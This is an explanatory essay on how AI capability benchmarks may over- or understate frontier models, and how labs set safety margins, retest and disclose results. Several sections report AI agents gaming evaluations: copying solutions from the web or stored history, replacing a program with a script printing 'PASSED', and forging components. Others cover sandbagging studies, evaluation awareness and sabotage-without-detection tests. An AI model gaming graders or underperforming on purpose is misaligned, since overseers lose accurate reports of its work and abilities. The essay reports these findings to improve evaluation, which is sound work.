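Contamination raises scores, because a model that has seen the answer doesn't need to work it out. OpenAI began to suspect it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a new setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included that setting, recalled from the software's release notes.

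OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original solution from a short hint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and solution when given only its ID number. The contamination affected all three companies' models because they had learned from the same public code.

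A model with internet access can also look up the solution during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports experiments by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 found the finished solution on the web in 57% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro and in the project's stored history in 9%. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

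When copying is blocked, scores drop less than the amount of copying suggests. Cursor found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes relied on a retrieved solution, which accounts for about 55 points of its score of 87.1. When it could no longer retrieve solutions, its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in another frontier model, which had copied solutions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Copying makes a success untrustworthy, but the model may still be able to solve the task without it.

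Look-up inflated models' scores by very different amounts. The table shows part of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the test with more programming languages:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (maximum effort) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
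| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, although its least flattering result was for its own model. Its test images predated a repair that removes later history from SWE-bench's copies of the software, so newer set-ups should leak fewer answers. Restricting internet access could also remove some legitimate help along with the answers.

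The difference matters for shared underestimation because faults that lower scores tend to lower the strongest models' scores together. A wrong answer key, for example, affects any model that solves the problem. Leaks tend to push some models ahead of others, since a leaked answer helps only a model that looks for it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index because models could copy the answers. With the replacement, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73.

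Leaks are also widespread. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna models exposed answers through stored history or web search. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes an earlier case in which Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks, cut performance by about 15%.

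### Reward hacking and a mistake in METR's curve

Besides looking up answers, agents can reward hack by interfering with the grading. Dan and colleagues showed that on the old SWE-bench Pro, an agent could get full marks without changing any of the software, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". In real test runs, Claude Opus 5, Gemini and Inkling forged software components that they couldn't download. The old set-up graded the work on the same machine and accepted the forgeries, but the forgeries failed when Dan and colleagues graded the work on a clean machine.

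METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but its reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. Counting only the legitimate successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. METR looks for these cases with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before changing its score.

The lower figure may itself be too low. Taking a shortcut doesn't show whether a model could have done the task honestly, but the copying experiments suggest that it often could. For this reason, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro credit for two shortcuts. The stricter rule is safer for claiming that a model can do something, but the 13-hour figure is also worth keeping when a lab is deciding whether a model might have crossed a threshold.

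On 3 March 2026, METR also fixed an error in its regularisation, a statistical technique that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The fix lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The error was in the calculation rather than the tasks, and it had made recent models look better than they were.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness could raise or lower scores. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research looked for this in GPT-5.5 by letting the model learn that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in both versions of one test, and 99.6% of the questions in another.

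But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in GPT-5.5's reasoning that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly partly because it guessed that Apollo was checking its honesty. The correct answers still reflect real ability, because a model can't fake knowledge it lacks. Apollo's scores therefore miss almost none of what the model can do. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.5 would do equally well if it had a reason to fail and didn't suspect that anyone was checking.

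Recognising a test can also raise a score. Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed copy of the program already contained the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and began searching for the fix instead of working one out. Neither Apollo's test nor this example measures how many points recognising a test adds or removes, so the net effect is unknown.

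### Do tests overstate what models can do in practice?

Critics of benchmarks often worry that tests overstate how well models do at real work. METR's own work provides some evidence for this. Its tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, and its early research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance was substantially lower when METR judged results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. METR also bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take, so an experienced employee would probably finish a "2-hour" task sooner.

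In software, the complaint is that a change can pass the hidden tests without being good enough to use. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that coding benchmarks don't match real software engineering, cites a March 2026 METR note which found that many changes that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the main version of the software.

Biology allows a more direct test, because researchers can watch people try to do the work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices, probably the joint trial whose preliminary results Google DeepMind cited. Among those who could use language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. If the models had greatly helped novices, the first figure would likely have been clearly higher. The models dated from mid-2025, when some had already scored well on written biology tests.

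But the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, those percentages amount to roughly four successes in one and five in the other. A simple calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about 7.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with models harming novices' chances, making no difference, or nearly doubling them. When more than nine in ten people fail with or without help, success rates are also a poor measure of whether the models helped anyone get further.

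The novices may also have been poor at drawing out what the models could do. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may leave out an important detail, or may miss a wrong answer. An experienced biologist could get much more from the same model. The novices' results are still the right measure of how much a model helps novices, because weak prompting is part of how they use it, but they provide much less reassurance about trained scientists or newer models.

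The evidence about rejected software changes is a good reason to doubt predictions about automated programming, but a weaker reason to doubt a model's hacking scores. This is because a company may reject a program that works but is hard to maintain, while an attacker needs it to work only once. Real attacks are messier than puzzles in other ways, though, since defenders respond and a failed attempt can give the attacker away.

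The objection can also hold when labs underestimate their models. A model might have solved 20 more test tasks with a better harness and still be of little use in a laboratory. A lab could therefore underestimate what the model can do on the test and overestimate the harm that a model with a given score would cause.

### The net direction in each subject

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board, which shows that a faulty shared test can understate several labs' models at the same time. The checks on held-back problems found no reliable sign that OpenAI's access had inflated its results. Few people would have missed a dangerous ability because of the low scores, since models were clearly improving quickly at mathematics.

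In coding, faults in shared tests can lower scores or raise them. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro with open access and 73.0% with restricted access. A rough calculation can assume that a quarter of the tasks are unfair because they reject correct work. If all of the model's 73 points came from the fair tasks, it passed 97% of them, and 87.1% was about ten points too low. If it also passed half of the unfair tasks by guesswork or memory, it passed only 81% of the fair ones, and 87.1% was about six points too high. The errors cancel out if it passed about 31% of the unfair tasks, but nobody has published its actual pass rate on them.

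Results on the repaired test suggest that the strongest models' old scores were too low. With internet access restricted to the model itself, all 11 systems scored at least 87.2%. But the repair also removed 89 tasks, and it doesn't stop models from using solutions they remember from training. Leaks helped some labs' models much more than others', so even if the old scores were too low on average, they may not have been too low for every lab.

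The two measured corrections to METR's time horizons both lowered the estimates. METR has made both, so the faults they fixed don't bias its current figures. The remaining fault is a shortage of very long tasks, which could make the newest models look either better or worse than they are.

In hacking and biology, the subjects that matter most for the labs' thresholds, faults in the tests don't show whether scores are too low or too high overall. The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath didn't cover the Virology Capabilities Test, Cybench or the labs' private sets. Known problems in hacking tests include refusals and inaccurate graders, which lower scores, and unintended shortcuts, which raise them. The case that hacking scores are too low therefore depends on the experiments with larger budgets and better harnesses. In biology, refusals can hide a model's knowledge, while written questions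 can overstate how much that knowledge helps someone in a laboratory. To find out which error is larger, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, many more participants, and a group of experienced users alongside the novices.

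## How do labs allow for what their tests may miss?

A lab that can't tell how much its tests have missed still has to decide whether to release the model. It can add a margin to the score, apply safeguards without waiting for proof that they're needed, test again later, let a competitor test the model, or publish enough detail for outsiders to spot a mistake. Any of these can make up for one lab's weak test, but some are much less effective when several labs' tests share the same weakness.

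### Safety margins in the labs' policies

METR recommends adding a safety margin to test results, to cover dangerous abilities that better prompts, tools or fine-tuning might unlock later. The developer might make those improvements before its next round of tests, or outsiders might, particularly if they steal the model's weights.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a capability threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as raw computing power. It also called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic planned to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. If effective compute grew almost fourfold between tests, only a factor of about 1.5 would be left for better elicitation. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a good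 agent improved results on one coding test as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. If a lab's tests lacked such an agent, that gain alone would exceed the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. It promised instead to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change its results. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

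The main text of Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains neither a buffer nor a specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and publishes regular reports arguing that its models' benefits justify their risks. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) outlines its argument about models that might act against their developer's wishes. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these might be stronger than it believes. It argues separately that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the capability estimate alone.

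Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound on its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these rules may soon change.

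Google DeepMind leaves a margin for missed ability by setting an alert threshold below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold, then failed a harder set of hacking challenges. This margin helps only if the company elicits the model's abilities well on the harder set. If the same weak harness limits the model's performance there, the alert leads only to another score that is too low.

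Barnett and Thiergart doubt that buffers of this kind are reliable, because the buffers depend on a milder ability appearing well before the dangerous one. The gap could be smaller than expected, or a third factor could produce both abilities together. If, for instance, a better elicitation method did this, a lab would get no warning period, and neither would any other lab whose models responded to the same method.

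### When every lab uses the same margin

A lab deciding how large a margin to use might look to METR's 2024 experiment, in which better prompts, tools and action selection raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 percentage points. That margin wouldn't cover the 24-point rise XBOW reported when it put GPT-5 in its hacking agent. XBOW's result doesn't prove METR's figure wrong, because XBOW used different tasks and changed the model rather than the harness. But harnesses can produce gains that large. With GPT-4o, Palisade's improved harness solved 36 more of 85 hacking tasks, a gain of 42 percentage points, in half as many attempts.

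The table shows three invented labs with a threshold of 60. All add 8 points to their scores, and then someone publishes a harness that raises each model's score by 24.

| Lab | Measured score | Score with margin | Score with the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 46 | 62 |
| B | 42 | 50 | 66 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 74 |

Even with the margin, each lab wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold. The labs can't correct one another, because all their adjusted scores are below 60.

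If three labs' margins each had a one in ten chance of being too small, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 times. That chance would rise to one in ten if the labs took their margin from the same study and the same new harness helped all their models equally. The real risk is probably between these figures, because some harnesses help one company's models much more than another's. Larger token budgets have helped more evenly, so a margin based on old, small budgets is more likely to fail at every lab at once.

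A lab can reduce this risk by using the largest plausible gain instead of the average. METR's two success rates each had a margin of error of six points, so if those errors were independent, the true gain could have been about 16 points. Adding 16 points would have put Lab C at 66 and left the other two below the threshold. Lab C's warning could then have prompted the others to look again. Labs could also each use a different method to measure the gap on their own models, which would make their margins less likely to all be too small at once.

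### Safeguards without proof

OpenAI has sometimes applied stronger safeguards before it had proof that a model needed them. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer by itself, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk, also as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that it did the same a month later with a general-purpose model.

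Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a similar rule. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

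Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a lab can make the right decision even when its estimate is far off. For example, good tests might put the chance that a model is above the threshold at 70%, while a lab with a weak harness puts it at 20%. If the lab applies safeguards only when the chance is above 50%, it will wrongly leave the model without them, but if its cutoff is 5%, it will correctly apply them. With the 5% cutoff, three labs using the same weak harness would all make the right decision, even though all three had underestimated their models.

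This rule protects against shared error better than a fixed margin does, but it still depends on what the labs accept as ruling out an ability. If they have all seen only small gains from better elicitation, they may all put the chance at 2% and skip the safeguards. The rule also does not protect against an ability that no lab has considered.

Once a lab has treated a model as High, it has to decide whether the model has reached the next level. OpenAI used test results to conclude that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no "plausible chance" of being High in AI self-improvement, and it later used test results to judge GPT-6 Astra in biology. Both decisions still relied on the models failing tests.

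OpenAI first warned that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence. By 1 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed that the model did reach that level. Precaution was justified in this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it would be.

### The cost of too much caution

If labs apply the rule too widely, they will put strong safeguards on many models that don't need them. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, slow its model releases.

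Limits on access also keep useful abilities from people who would use them well. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Such a tool could help many defenders, but it could also help attackers. Restricting access is easier to justify when a model has been shown to find such flaws than when its developer merely can't rule out that it could.

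Precautions become much more disruptive at higher capability levels. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a High rating required safeguards before release. For a Critical rating, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A 5% chance that a model has reached a level may be enough to justify filtering requests about viruses, but a lab that stopped development every time might never finish a model. Labs therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence at the higher level, even though a shared underestimate could do the most harm there.

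Too many precautionary ratings would make the ratings less informative. If every new model is rated High, outsiders can't tell from the rating which ones worry the lab most. Publishing the test results and the reasons for each rating would preserve some of that information. The lab also has less reason to improve a test whose result no longer affects its decision.

### Testing again after release

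Harnesses improve after a model's release, so a result that was accurate in March can be too low by September. Under Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic checked new and existing models to see whether they needed a full assessment. The trigger was either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure their effect.

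Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. It says it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That is a reasonable tradeoff, but six months is a long time for a model in public use. XBOW, for example, announced its results with GPT-5 eight days after OpenAI released the model.

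The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months that covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. Anthropic also commits to publishing extra analyses between reports, but only when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model or uses a significantly riskier one internally. If an outsider published a much better harness for an older Claude model, the policy wouldn't require a new analysis until the next report.

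Repeating a test in the same harness will mostly reproduce its errors, so to correct a shared error, a lab has to use something that wasn't in the original test, such as a new agent, a larger budget or a technique that users have discovered. After release, it can draw on the work of thousands of outsiders with different methods, which no lab has beforehand. It can also look at how people use the model. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, mainly to catch harmful behaviour, but the records could also reveal an ability that its tests had missed.

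A discovery about one company's model also gives the others something specific to test. If Palisade's harness had led every lab to retest its models on hacking puzzles, for example, the labs would have learned whether they had all missed the same ability. But a correction after release may come too late. Although a lab can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

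### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of check in the summer of 2025, when each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when given conflicting ones, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse.

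These tests mostly measured how the models tended to behave, not what they could do. As a partial exception, Anthropic also measured whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. But the exercise didn't test whether either company had underestimated its models' ability to hack or to help make biological weapons. The models were also already public, so the exercise couldn't have caught a missed ability before release. It is evidence that competitors can test each other's models, but not that doing so corrects capability estimates.

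An exchange of capability tests could be more informative, as these invented scores show:

| Model | Lab A's harness | Lab B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 55 | 40 |
| Lab B's model | 60 | 45 |

Without an exchange, Lab A would report 55 and Lab B would report 45, so Lab A's model would look more capable. With all four scores, both labs can see that Lab B's model is stronger and that each model scores 15 points lower with Lab B's harness than with Lab A's. If the threshold were 50, Lab B would learn from the exchange that its model had crossed it.

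The exchange shows only where the two harnesses differ. If neither preserves the model's earlier reasoning, all four scores could be too low, and nothing in the table would show it. The labs would learn more by choosing a partner whose methods differ most from their own, or by asking the partner to design new tests instead of running its usual ones.

### Reporting rules

Europe's code of practice requires signatories to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers. It also tells them to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should account for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and how accurate similar past assessments were. Considering past accuracy is sensible for a single company, but if all the signatories consult the same few assessments, they may arrive at the same inadequate margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance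 Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company's practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

STREAM is a voluntary standard for what labs disclose about their chemical and biological benchmark tests. Its checklist of 28 criteria includes the model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and the team invited the companies to dispute the results.

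Of 23 criteria, 16 were each met fully or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would disprove the lab's conclusion about its model. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or a weak test, or whether three labs' low scores have the same cause.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows why such details matter. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a nine-point improvement that the original result had not shown. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its limit.

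Google DeepMind also used the single-answer version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so two labs relied on a format that could hide progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored somewhat higher than its predecessors. Google DeepMind's report also left out human baselines. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison on the virology test is approximate because the expert score came from the harder version.

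Detailed reports let outsiders find techniques that every lab has left out, as the Future of Life Institute did with fine-tuning. But disclosure alone doesn't improve a test, and a lab could get full marks for describing a poor harness in perfect detail. Some details could also help attackers or spoil a private test, so STREAM gives credit when a lab explains that it has withheld sensitive information and a third party vouches for the missing details.

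### Comparable scores or the highest scores?

Evaluators need a common setup to compare models, but they can draw out the most from each model only with a harness tailored to it. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators recommends choosing the setup according to the claim being tested. Labs need the tailored result when deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Checking whether labs underestimate the same abilities requires both results.

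Three models might all score 40 in a common harness, then 70, 68 and 45 after each lab tailors a harness to its own model. The third model may be weaker on these tasks, or its developer may have tailored its harness less well. The tailored scores alone don't show which, but the tie in the common harness gives the third lab a reason to look for another 25 points. If all three labs had reported only the common score, they would have agreed on 40 and underestimated two of the models by about 30 points.

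ARC Prize already publishes two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one from its standard harness and one from a harness suited to OpenAI's models. Labs could do the same for their dangerous-capability tests, though it would cost more. A lab's best harness for hacking may be too dangerous to publish, but the lab could keep it private and still publish both scores and the budget. Over several releases, these scores would show how large the gaps between harnesses usually are and whether the gaps at different labs grow together. A margin based on these scores would be better supported than one based on a single experiment with GPT-4.
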